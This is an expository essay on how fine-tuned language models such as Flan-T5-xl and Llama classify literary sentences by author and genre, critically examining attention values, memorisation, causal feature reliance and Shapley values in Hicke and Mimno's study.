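# Finding the textual features behind a language model's classification: attention, embeddings and the limits of syntactic ablation

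## How a fine-tuned language model classifies a text

Text classification means sorting pieces of writing into classes fixed in advance, such as spam or ordinary mail, one author or another, horror or mystery. Scholars were doing this long before language models existed. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of common words such as "upon" to distinguish Alexander Hamilton's *Federalist Papers* from James Madison's. Anyone could see which words their method used to tell the two men apart.

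A modern classifier usually starts from a language model, a program that has learned the statistics of text from an enormous quantity of it. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier can beat word counting even on a single sentence, but it uses millions or billions of numerical weights to produce a label and gives no reasons for it. Researchers have to work out which features of the text mattered, a feature being any describable property, such as punctuation, pronouns or word order. They inspect numbers that the model computes along the way, chiefly attention values and embeddings, or they edit the text and see whether the predictions change. Judging either kind of evidence takes some knowledge of how the model produces a label.

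### From a sentence to a label

*Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) studies whether language models can recognise literary style and what they use to do it. Its sample sentence comes from *Oliver Twist*, where Mrs. Sowerberry shows Oliver to his bed, "taking up a dim and dirty lamp, and leading the way upstairs".

The first step is to split the sentence into tokens, which are pieces drawn from a fixed vocabulary. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the T5 family of models, with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces. Common words are single tokens, but rarer words are split into several. For example, the surname of Virginia Woolf's Mrs Ramsay becomes "Ram" and "say". Punctuation marks are also tokens, and "she" and "She" are separate entries in the vocabulary.

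A table inside the model then maps each token to a list of numbers, its embedding. The list has 768 entries in the baseline T5 model. At this stage "lamp" has the same list in every sentence in English. What changes that is a stack of layers, in an architecture called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed for machine translation. Each layer recomputes the list at every position by mixing in material from other positions, and the mixing follows one formula:

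$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Multiplying a position's current list by three matrices learned in training gives three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. *Q* stacks all the queries, one row per position, and *K* and *V* do the same for keys and values. The raised ⊤ swaps the rows and columns of *K*, so *QK*⊤ is a grid holding the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a large one means a good match. The key length *d*ₖ is 64 in both the original transformer and the baseline T5. Dot products tend to grow with this length, and dividing by its square root keeps them in a range where training still works. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing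 by the row's total. These weights are the attention values. Multiplying by *V* averages the value lists using these weights.

Suppose, for example, that after the division the query from "lamp" scores 2 against "dirty", 1 against "dim" and 0 against "a". If we ignore all other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of what this step adds at "lamp" comes from the value list of "dirty".

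A real model repeats this computation many times. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such computations, called heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices. The baseline T5 has twelve heads in each of twelve layers, so its first stack alone computes 144 attention values from one word to another. Between attention steps, a small network transforms each position separately, and every step adds its result to the existing list instead of replacing it. The final list for each position is a contextual embedding, so the "bed" under Mrs. Sowerberry's counter now has different numbers from the bed of a river.

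Attention by itself does not depend on word order. If the words are shuffled, the formula gives each word the same result as before, in its new place. Designers therefore add position information separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings. T5 adds a learned number to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens. In T5's first stack, word order affects the computation only through these numbers.

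That first stack is the encoder, which processes the input. A second stack, the decoder, produces the output one token at a time. Its layers contain an extra attention step, cross-attention, in which the queries come from the output produced so far and the keys and values come from the encoder. This is how the Dickens sentence influences the answer. A final softmax gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and T5 in its standard set-up outputs the most likely one.

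The label is a short piece of text. Raffel and colleagues treat every task as generating text, and in classification the correct output is one of a few agreed words. The model can still generate something else, such as "hamburger", to use their example. They counted any such output as wrong but never saw one in practice. Other classifiers, such as those built on the encoder-only model BERT, output a single prediction for the whole passage instead of generating text.

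### Fine-tuning, and two families of model

The weights in all these matrices come from two rounds of training. The first, pre-training, needs no labels. T5 learns to predict the tokens missing from a passage after 15% of them have been deleted at random and each gap marked with a placeholder. Models such as Meta's Llama learn to predict the next token. The second round, fine-tuning, adjusts the weights further using labelled examples, so that the correct label becomes more probable.

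Pre-training contributes a lot to a fine-tuned model's performance. Raffel and colleagues trained the same model on a standard set of language tasks with and without pre-training, and the average score was 83.28 with it and 66.22 without it. A classifier of novels has therefore learned a great deal of English before fine-tuning, and it may already have been trained on the novels themselves.

T5 and Llama also differ in architecture. T5 is an encoder-decoder model whose encoder lets every position draw on every other, so the contextual embedding of the first word reflects the last word too. Llama is a decoder-only model, in which a single stack handles both input and output and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. It has no cross-attention because it has no separate encoder for the output to draw on.

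This difference affects how a researcher has to lay out the task. In the preprint by Hicke and Mimno, the Llama template puts the passage first and the cue "AUTHOR:" after it, and the model continues with a name. The cue would not be useful before the passage, because none of the passage would be available at that point. The T5 template puts the cue first, then one of the placeholders from pre-training, then the passage. T5 fills the placeholder with the author's name, just as it filled placeholders with deleted phrases during pre-training. The T5 target repeats the passage after the name.

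Hicke and Mimno used Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, in four sizes from 60 million weights to 3 billion (Flan-T5-xl). They also used Llama-3-8b, which has 8 billion. To save memory, they stored Llama's weights at four bits each and fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The compressed Llama did not expose its intermediate values, so the study's analysis of model internals covers only Flan-T5-xl.

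### Twenty-seven authors and five genres

Hicke and Mimno tested whether a model could identify the author or genre of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words, which is very little text for stylometry. For authorship, they started with an existing collection of 100 English novels and kept the 27 authors who had three novels with enough sentences of that length. This left 81 novels published between 1839 and 1937, by authors including Dickens, Charlotte Brontë and Woolf. For genre, they assembled 30 novels by 30 authors, six each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction.

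The division into training and test data matters more than the size of the dataset. One novel per author and one per genre, the withheld novels, were not used in training. The other novels supplied both training and test sentences, with no sentence used for both. In the author task, each of these novels supplied 540 sentences for training and 101 for testing.

Withholding whole books is meant to stop a model from classifying a sentence by recognising the novel it comes from. A model trained on other pages of *Oliver Twist* can learn that "Sowerberry" goes with Dickens and label the lamp sentence correctly without having learned anything about how Dickens wrote. The same shortcut exists for genre, where a model need only recognise which of 25 familiar books a sentence comes from. Withholding the whole novel removes most of this shortcut, but some leakage remains in the author task. H. Rider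 Haggard's three books are *King Solomon's Mines*, *She* and *She and Allan*, and whichever one is withheld, one of its leading characters also appears in another.

Hicke and Mimno used two bag-of-words methods as baselines. These count words and ignore their order. The first, a support vector machine, learns how strongly each word indicates each author, with extra weight for words that are rare in the collection. The second, cosine delta, is an established technique in authorship studies that compares word-frequency profiles and picks the author whose profile is closest.

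Every method beat chance on both tasks. The two largest models, Llama and Flan-T5-xl, did best, with over 50% accuracy on authors and over 70% on genres, and Llama was the more accurate of the two. On the author task, the fine-tuned Llama labelled 5,021 sentences correctly, or about 61% if the test set had 8,181 sentences, as the split implies.

These overall figures are inflated because most of the test sentences come from novels that also supplied training data: two thirds of them in the author task and five sixths in the genre task. The results on withheld novels are the ones that bear on style. On these, the two large models reached about 6.5 times chance for authors and 2.5 times chance for genres. Chance is 3.7% with 27 authors and 20% with five genres, so the models' accuracy was roughly 24% and 50%. Naming the right author of an unfamiliar Victorian sentence one time in four is still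 impressive, though well below the overall figure.

The genre result is the less reliable of the two. It rests on 300 sentences from five books, one per genre, among them *Carmilla* for horror and *The Prince and the Pauper* for historical fiction, so one unusual book could change it noticeably. The genre novels also run from 1726 to 2003, and three of the six historical novels are translations, so period and translator may explain part of the result attributed to genre. Hicke and Mimno acknowledge the problem of period, but reply that genres do belong to periods and that the date ranges often overlap.

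Small differences also call for caution because the reported accuracies come from one training run per model. The error bars come from resampling the results, so they reflect chance variation in the choice of test sentences but not in training. Raffel and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and found that scores on most tasks varied by less than 1% of their value, but on a task with only 56 validation examples the standard deviation was over three points. The gap between 24% and 3.7% is too wide to be explained by such variation, but a change of two or three points after an edit to the text might not be.

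Accuracy also varied widely between authors. When the models were wrong, they tended to name one of a few authors, whom Hicke and Mimno call "scapegoats". George Gissing was among the top two scapegoats for every transformer model. In the genre task, fantasy, horror and mystery each received roughly 30% of Llama's wrong answers, while the other two genres received only about 3% each. An author's score therefore depends partly on which name a model defaults to when the evidence is weak.

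These figures are the same in the February 2025 preprint and the version published that June in *Computational Humanities Research*. Hicke and Mimno looked for features that "define" style in the preprint, but changed the verb to the more defensible "characterize" in the published article.

### What the models had memorised

The novels of all 27 authors are out of copyright or nearly so, and they are widely available online. A model's pre-training data could therefore have included *Oliver Twist* with Dickens's name attached, even if the novel was withheld from fine-tuning.

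Hicke and Mimno therefore tested the models before fine-tuning them. They adapted a prompt from *Speak, Memory*, a 2023 study by Chang, Cramer and colleagues of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. The original test hides a character's name in a passage that contains no other names, so a model can supply it only by knowing the book. The adapted prompt asks for the author instead. It states that the passage was in the model's training data, gives two solved examples (Jane Austen and Louisa May Alcott) and requires a guess. They reasoned that an untuned model is unlikely to hold a stylistic profile of every author in the set, so a high rate of correct names would suggest that it had memorised the texts.

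The two models differed greatly. The table also includes a second test, in which the models chose an excerpt's genre from a list of five.

| Test before fine-tuning | Llama-3-8b | Flan-T5-xl |
|---|---|---|
| Author named, author test set | 33.11% | 0.01% |
| Author named, genre test set | 42.06% | 0.22% |
| Genre chosen from five | 56.89% | 44.39% |

Flan-T5-xl's score of 0.01% represents a single correctly attributed sentence. Llama's score of a third is far higher than guessing could produce, since a model that always answered "Charles Dickens" would score 3.7%. Llama also did better with more famous authors. Hicke and Mimno measured fame by the length of an author's Wikipedia page and found a correlation of 0.65 with Llama's success.

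The fine-tuned Llama seems to have gone on using what it had memorised. Of its 5,021 correct answers, 2,177 were on sentences whose author the untuned model had also named. Those counts imply that it was right on about 80% of the sentences the untuned model had got right and on about 52% of the rest. Memory is not the only possible explanation, since a sentence with a telltale name in it would be easy for both versions. The fine-tuned model also did much worse on Dickens, naming him for only 44.22% of his sentences, compared with 88.45% for the untuned model. Over the same change, the score for Marie Corelli, a bestseller in her day and now little read, rose from 1.3% to 62.05%. Hicke and Mimno suggest that fine-tuning overwrote some of what the model had memorised and used the capacity for authors it had lacked. Alternatively, the untuned model's Dickens score may have been inflated, because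 the prompt forces a guess and "Dickens" is an obvious guess for Victorian prose.

A correct label is evidence about style only if style produced it. If Llama matches the lamp sentence to a stored passage that carries Dickens's name, its answer is no evidence about his punctuation or his pronouns. Editing the sentence would then measure how much it can change before the match fails, which a researcher could easily mistake for a finding about prose. Even large changes may not break the match. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, asked a range of models, including the later Llama 3.1, for the title and author of passages from 20 novels. The models got 63.8% of the English passages right on average, and shuffling all the words in published translations of the same books lowered accuracy by only 7%.

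Flan-T5-xl's near-zero score is reassuring, but it does not prove that the model had memorised nothing. The prompt tests only whether the model can name a passage's author, and measured memory depends heavily on the question. In experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the book and author of 69.4% of passages in new machine translations but supplied a missing character's name in only 6.3%. Flan-T5-xl may retain traces of these novels that this prompt does not detect. The cleaning of T5's pre-training text gives some reason to doubt that it retains many. Raffel and colleagues kept only one copy of any three-sentence stretch that occurred more than once, which would have removed most of the repetitions of a novel posted on fifty websites. They also dropped every line that did not end in closing punctuation, which would have removed much of the text of a book with fixed line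 breaks.

Before any fine-tuning, Flan-T5-xl identified the right genre for 44.39% of excerpts, more than twice the chance rate, but almost never named the author. It must have already learned some general association between wording and genre. Fine-tuning improved its accuracy on withheld novels by only 14%, and Llama's by 3.67%. Any claim about what these models learned from the 25 genre novels in training has to account for what they could already do.

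Flan-T5-xl is the better model for studying authorship. It seems to have learned most of what it uses to recognise an author from the training sentences, and researchers can inspect its attention values and contextual embeddings.

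## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Suppose a researcher inspects Flan-T5-xl and concludes that it uses semicolons to recognise Dickens. That conclusion could mean any of five things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

| Claim | Exact meaning |
|---|---|
| The feature predicts the class | In the data, texts with the feature belong to the class more often, or less often, than texts without it |
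| A probe can read the feature from the model's internal states | A small classifier of a stated kind, trained on those states, identifies the feature in new texts |
| The model attends to the feature | At a stated place in the model, the tokens that carry the feature receive high attention values |
| Editing the feature changes the output | The model's output for a particular edited text differs from its output for the original |
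| The model relies on the feature | The feature plays a causal part in producing the output |

Whether a feature predicts a class depends only on the data. If Dickens uses more semicolons than the other 26 authors, semicolons predict Dickens even if nobody trains a classifier. A classifier trained on the novels could learn to use semicolons to reduce its errors, but it may do just as well with other features.

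*Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to read a feature from a model's internal states. Researchers choose a representation (such as the embedding of one token), a property to predict and a family of probes, then train a probe on some texts and score it on others. The choice of family matters because the success of a powerful enough probe would reveal little about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, contextual embeddings contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself, so such a probe could recover from the embeddings anything about semicolons that can be recovered from the text.

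A high attention weight on a semicolon describes one step of the model's computation. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that attention weights apply to representations that may already contain information from other parts of the input. In Flan-T5-xl, a cross-attention weight on the semicolon therefore also applies to any information the encoder has mixed into the semicolon's representation from the clauses on either side.

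Editing differs from all of these because it intervenes in the process instead of observing it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with associations at the bottom, effects of interventions in the middle, and counterfactual claims about a single case at the top. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For example, a probe may predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request, but something in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal. An edit rules out that kind of common cause, but it can change more than the feature being tested. Deleting a semicolon also runs two clauses together, and the output may change for that reason.

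### A counterfactual definition

To say that a feature played a causal part in a prediction is, roughly, to say that the prediction would have been different without it. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, made this idea exact for text classifiers. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowdworkers rewrite them so that one aspect, such as the food, changed while everything else stayed the same. For a feature *C* that has the value *c* in a text *x*, the effect on a single prediction is

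$$\Delta_C(x)=f(x_{C\to c'})-f(x)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's list of class probabilities, and the other text is *x* as it would have been if *C* had taken the value *c*′. If the difference is not zero, the model relies on *C* when it classifies *x*. The average effect over many texts is

$$\overline{\Delta}_C=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c')]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(C=c)]$$

Here 𝔼 is an average, and *do* means that someone sets the feature's value. Comparing sentences that already have semicolons with sentences that don't is a different calculation, because the two groups probably also differ in length and in many other ways.

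Running the model on a second text is easy. The difficulty is deciding what the second text should be, which the definition leaves open.

Most features have more than one alternative. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict star ratings and found that turning negative remarks about food into positive ones raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, while removing the negative remarks raised it by only 1.00. Both numbers measure reliance on food quality. Even a precise instruction can be carried out in different ways. The dataset includes 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal, and human raters usually rated the two versions within a star of each other, but not always the same. The alternative to a semicolon could be a comma, a full stop or nothing, and a model might respond differently to each.

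It is also unclear what else should stay the same when a feature is changed. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated texts from an explicit causal model, including personal statements by job applicants. In their model, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through things like education and work experience. When they changed the gender, they recomputed these other facts and then generated the new statement. A classifier that ignored every indication of gender but used education would still change its output. By contrast, the crowdworkers who edited the restaurant reviews had to leave the other aspects alone. Keeping the other aspects fixed is the better rule for deciding what a classifier relies on, since otherwise the effect of education is attributed to gender.

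An average effect can hide a model's reliance on a feature. Suppose that masking pronouns raises the probability of the correct author by 0.2 in half the sentences and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though the model relies on pronouns in every sentence. To measure sensitivity, Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction.

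Other measures are based on the model's mistakes. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines "model reliance" as the change in a model's loss, a measure of its error, when a new random draw replaces the feature. Hicke and Mimno use the change in accuracy, which is cruder. Accuracy stays the same if newly correct and newly wrong predictions cancel out, if the probabilities shift without changing the predicted label, or if the model switches from one wrong author to another.

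### Idle, backup and stand-in features

Suppose a probe can tell from Flan-T5-xl's embeddings whether a sentence is in the past tense, but nothing in the rest of the computation depends on tense. Changing the tense would then leave every probability unchanged, even if tense predicted the author, so the definition correctly implies that the model doesn't rely on tense. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's (2023) criteria for representation, which similarly require that the system use the information to perform its task.

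Backup features cause more trouble because they can hide a model's reliance on another feature. A classifier might answer "Dickens" whenever it finds the name "Sowerberry" and use punctuation only when it finds no familiar name. If a sentence has both the name and Dickens's punctuation, and a researcher masks the name, the classifier uses the punctuation and still answers "Dickens". If the researcher removes only the punctuation, the classifier still finds the name and gives the same answer. Testing one feature at a time could therefore show no effect for either feature, even though the name produced the original answer.

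Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same puzzle using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If removing something changes the outcome, that is enough to show it was a cause, but some causes can be removed without changing the outcome. Mueller writes about components inside networks, where researchers have found "backup heads" that behave like Billy's rock. He also notes that when several causes act at once in a network, their effects often add together, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

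For the imaginary classifier, the remedy is to remove the name first and then test the punctuation:

$$f(x_{\text{no name, no punctuation}})-f(x_{\text{no name}})$$

A non-zero result means the model relies on punctuation when no familiar name is available, so any claim of reliance has to specify which texts it covers. Mueller recommends adding features as well as removing them, which here could mean putting "Sowerberry" into a sentence by Woolf. But the number of combinations soon becomes a problem, since with ten features there are 1,023 different sets to remove.

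A feature can also stand in for another one. When Hicke and Mimno compared attention values for correct and incorrect genre labels, the word most distinctive of the correct ones was "the". They suggest that it may stand in for the use of concrete nouns. The model might respond to "the" itself, which could be more common where there are more concrete nouns. Or it might respond to the nouns, with attention falling on "the" because its contextual embedding contains information about the noun that follows. Edits to the text could distinguish these possibilities. Changing "the lamp" to "her lamp" removes the article but keeps the concrete noun, and changing it to "the hope" does the opposite. If only the loss of the article changes the output, the model relies on the article and not on concrete nouns, even though they predict the genre.

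### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They take these terms from earlier work, and argue that researchers often confuse the two and that the confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe the model actually reached its prediction that way.

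In their view, human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Someone who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would find the content words more convincing, trust the model more in those cases and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

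Literary explanations are especially open to this mistake because readers have strong intuitions about style. Hicke and Mimno write that it "makes intuitive sense" for punctuation and capitals to carry information about authors but not genres, since authors are more likely to develop such habits. That intuition makes the explanation more plausible, but not more faithful. If the result had gone the other way, the clipped dialogue of detective stories would have explained it equally well. They also find that "her" and "she" receive distinctive attention in sentences by women, perhaps because female authors write about women more often or in a different way. Counting pronouns in the novels would test the first suggestion and show whether pronouns predict the author's sex, but not whether Flan-T5-xl relies on them.

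Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always diverge from it on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Some tests of faithfulness erase supposedly important words and check whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that fails when there is a backup feature.

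### The model, the dataset and the style

A faithful explanation of Flan-T5-xl describes the model, but a literary scholar usually wants to know about Dickens. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon, the real-world process that generated the data. The dataset lies between the model and the phenomenon, and can itself be a target of inference.

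*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the credit a feature gets for a model's predictions can depend on whether a method explains the model or the data. Chen and colleagues trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict whether people would die within five years. They then divided the credit for its predictions among the features in two ways. One method, which breaks the correlations between features, gave body mass index no credit because the model never used it. The other, which respects the correlations, gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues regard both answers as legitimate. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model used, whereas a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response is more interested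 in the data.

Studying one model can mislead us about a dataset, because another model could predict equally well using different features. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) therefore measures reliance as a range across all the models of a given kind that predict about equally well. For example, Toker and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on the same generated interviews with nurses to predict workplace violence. The true effect of changing a nurse's gender was 1.27 on their scale. The estimated effect was 1.31 with Qwen-2.5, 1.19 with DeBERTa and 0.74 with T5. A researcher who examined only T5 would have underestimated the effect by about 40%.

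Abraham and colleagues could compare their model with the phenomenon directly, because people had rated the edited reviews. An improvement in food raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84 stars it added to human ratings. BERT overreacted to an improvement in service, with a rise of 1.42 stars against 0.98 in the human ratings. There is no comparable human measurement for Dickens's style.

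Hicke and Mimno nevertheless make claims about style based on evidence about their models. After shuffling the words in their test sentences, they conclude that the models are heavily "reliant" on sequence-level information. At the end of the paper, they describe word order and pronouns as significant for characterising authorial and genre-level style. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, such an inference requires a question that the best possible predictor could help to answer. The researcher must also estimate how far the actual model falls short of that predictor and how much error comes from having a limited number of texts. Even then, the result is an association between text and class, and a causal conclusion requires further assumptions.

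The literary-style study does not meet these conditions. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible predictor would be on single sentences from a withheld novel, so we can't tell how far short of it Flan-T5-xl falls. The error from having so few texts is also hard to estimate, because the study withheld only one novel per class. Shuffled sentences are a more basic problem, because the best predictor is the one that makes the fewest errors on real prose, and two predictors could agree on every sentence in every novel but disagree on shuffled ones. A model's response to shuffled sentences is useful in an audit, but by itself it is not evidence of how Dickens wrote.

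Classification also limits what the study can find out about style. Training rewards a model for using whatever separates Dickens from the other 26 authors in the collection. A trait he shares with Wilkie Collins and Thackeray may be central to his prose but of little use in telling him apart from them. If the collection contained different authors, the useful features could change, even though Dickens's novels would be the same.

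## Attention values as evidence

To find the words that Flan-T5-xl uses, Hicke and Mimno took the cross-attention values "as a proxy for influence" and looked for the tokens that received the most attention.

### From attention values to ranked words

Hicke and Mimno paired every test sentence with every possible answer. For example, they ran the lamp sentence from *Oliver Twist* through the fine-tuned model with "Charles Dickens" as the output, then with each of the other 26 names, regardless of what the model would have answered by itself. Each time, they recorded the attention values from the name's tokens to every token in the input. Flan-T5-xl has 24 decoder layers with 32 heads each, so there are 768 values for each pair of tokens. Hicke and Mimno do not explain how they reduced these to one.

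Adding up the values for each token over the test set mostly picked out common tokens, such as "the" and the full stop. Averaging them favoured rare ones. Neither list revealed much about style, so they turned to a statistic called "fightin' words", which the political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn published in 2008. It finds the words that distinguish one collection of texts from another. For a word *w* and collections *i* and *j*, the calculation is

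$$\delta_w=\log\frac{y_{wi}+\alpha_w}{n_i+\alpha_0-y_{wi}-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_{wj}+\alpha_w}{n_j+\alpha_0-y_{wj}-\alpha_w}$$

$$z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_{wi}+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_{wj}+\alpha_w}}}$$

Here *y* is the number of times the word occurs in a collection and *n* is the collection's total word count. The term *α*<sub>w</sub> is a small count added in advance to keep rare words from getting extreme values, and *α*<sub>0</sub> is the sum of these counts over the vocabulary. *δ* compares the odds of the word occurring in the two collections, and *z* is *δ* divided by its estimated standard error. Suppose "her" accounts for 300 of 10,000 words by women and 150 of 10,000 words by men. Without the small added counts, *δ* is 0.71 and *z* is 7.1, a difference much too large to attribute to chance.

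Hicke and Mimno kept the formula but replaced the word counts with summed attention values. They compared each author with all the others, did the same for each genre, and listed the twenty highest- and twenty lowest-scoring tokens for each. They also compared female authors with male authors, and correct answers with incorrect ones.

Hicke and Mimno report that punctuation makes up 16% of the most distinctive tokens for authors and 12% for genres, and pronouns 12.96% and 11.5%. Pronouns were the most common kind of stop word (very frequent words such as "the" and "of") in both tasks. In the comparison by sex, "her" and "she" were the two tokens most distinctive of women, while the only pronouns among the fifty most distinctive of men were "we", "us", "our" and "his". They conclude that pronouns matter for style and that punctuation matters slightly more for authors than for genres.

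The percentages are easy to misread, because they cover the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest. Counting the printed lists with the study's own inventory of pronouns gives 140 out of 1,080 for authors and 23 out of 200 for genres, which are exactly the reported shares. The high-scoring tokens alone give a different picture:

| Share of listed tokens | Authors | Genres |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, high and low lists (as reported) | 16% | 12% |
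| Punctuation, high lists only | about 10% | about 10% |
| Pronouns, high and low lists (as reported) | 12.96% | 11.5% |
| Pronouns, high lists only | about 8% | 10% |

The difference in punctuation between authors and genres therefore comes from the low lists, where a mark appears because it received less attention for one author than for the rest. Including those lists is reasonable, since avoiding semicolons can be as much a habit as using them, but the result then depends as much on missing marks as on present ones. For Dickens, the dash is the only mark that scores high. The hyphen and the colon score low, and the semicolon is in neither list.

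The article gives stop words as 26.5% of the distinctive tokens for authors and 23.7% for genres, but these figures seem to be swapped. The genre lists contain 200 tokens, and no whole number out of 200 gives 23.7%, while 53 out of 200 is 26.5%.

### Frequency or attention?

A bigger problem is that summed attention depends on how often a word occurs. Go back to the 300 and 150 uses of "her", and imagine a model that gives every token in every sentence an attention value of 0.02. The sums for "her" are then 6 out of 200 for women and 3 out of 200 for men. The formula gives the same *δ* as before, 0.71, even though this model treats "her" like any other word. (The value of *z* drops from 7.1 to 1.0 simply because the numbers are smaller, so with attention values it no longer measures statistical significance, although it can still rank words.)

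The finding about "her" and "she" could therefore reflect word counts. The lists for individual authors are consistent with this. "Her" scores high for four of the seven women, but also for Gissing, Hardy and Henry James, who wrote novels about women. "I" scores high for Charlotte Brontë, Dickens and Stevenson, who each have at least one novel here with a first-person narrator. Hicke and Mimno recognise that the pronouns mostly separate first-person from third-person narration. An author chooses between these for each book, so the choice is not necessarily a constant of style.

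Characters' names provide a clearer test. The highest-scoring tokens for Dickens are "Oliver" and "Joe", and most of the others are pieces of names, such as the "umble" of Mr. Bumble. Hicke and Mimno warn that sentences from novels used in training may account for names like these. But Kipling's list includes "Harvey", "Manuel" and "Dan", the names of characters in *Captains Courageous*, the Kipling novel withheld from training. The model could not have learned from fine-tuning that "Harvey" indicates Kipling, and before fine-tuning it could name almost no authors. "Harvey" most likely scores high because it appears in many of the Kipling test sentences and in hardly any others. Similarly, "Philip" is among the lowest-scoring tokens for 20 of the 27 authors, presumably because their novels seldom mention a Philip.

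A simple control would be to apply fightin' words to the ordinary word counts of the same sentences. If a token ranks equally high there, its rank comes from word use in the novels. Only a difference between the two rankings would be evidence about the model. Hicke and Mimno don't report this comparison.

Some tokens come from the prompt and are equally frequent in every input. Each input in the author task starts with "AUTHOR:" and a placeholder, and T5 splits the first word into "AU", "TH" and "OR". One of these pieces or the placeholder appears in the lists of 24 of the 27 authors. All three pieces score high for Henry James and low for Thackeray and Trollope. Frequency cannot explain this difference, so the model's attention must vary between authors. But the word "AUTHOR" contains no information about who wrote the sentence after it. The variation may come from the encoder, which mixes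 the sentence into the representation of the prompt, or from the decoder, whose queries change with the name it is writing. In either case, a token's presence in an author's list does not show that the author favours it.

Comparing correct with incorrect answers avoids the frequency problem, because the same sentences appear on both sides. Hicke and Mimno scaled the totals because each correct author has 26 incorrect alternatives and each correct genre has four. For genres, the tokens most distinctive of correct answers were mainly punctuation, stop words and short word fragments. For authors, they were a mixture of name fragments and words such as "biography", "locker" and "junk", which have no obvious connection to style.

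Timing complicates this comparison, because a decoder computes the attention used to choose a token before that token exists. Before the first piece of a genre's name, the decoder has produced only "GENRE:", so its attention is the same whether the name will turn out right or wrong. Differences can arise only at later pieces of the name, or in the step after each piece, when the model is already choosing the next token. Some of the attention in that later step is unrelated to classification, because the T5 target repeats the passage after the label, so once the name is complete the model has to copy the passage's first word.

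### Shapley values

Hicke and Mimno also tried a measure of influence that does not depend on attention. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. Here the players are the *n* words of a sentence, and the winnings are the model's score for a label. The value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

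where *N* is the full set of words, *S* is any set that leaves out word *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the words in *S* are present. In effect, the words join the sentence one at a time, in every possible order, and each gets the average change in the score when it joins.

The Shapley calculation should help with backup features, such as the punctuation that the imaginary classifier uses when "Sowerberry" is absent. Suppose the probability of "Dickens" is 0.9 if at least one of the two features is present and 0.04 if neither is. Removing one feature at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley calculation gives each 0.43, because it averages over the order in which the features are added, and the first raises the probability by 0.86 while the second adds nothing.

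The exact calculation is impractical because a sentence of 30 words has more than a billion subsets. Hicke and Mimno used an approximation based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input's embedding changes slightly. They estimated each word's influence on each token of the label, then combined the estimates over the test set.

The results resembled those for the raw attention totals. The words with the highest average values were rare, mostly names but also unusual words like "freckled" and "unbaptised". Common words such as "the", "of" and "and" had the highest sums. An average over one or two occurrences can be very high by chance, and a sum over thousands of occurrences mainly measures frequency. Many pronouns also had high sums, but Hicke and Mimno accept that this may only reflect how common they are, and conclude that the values give no clear information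 about style.

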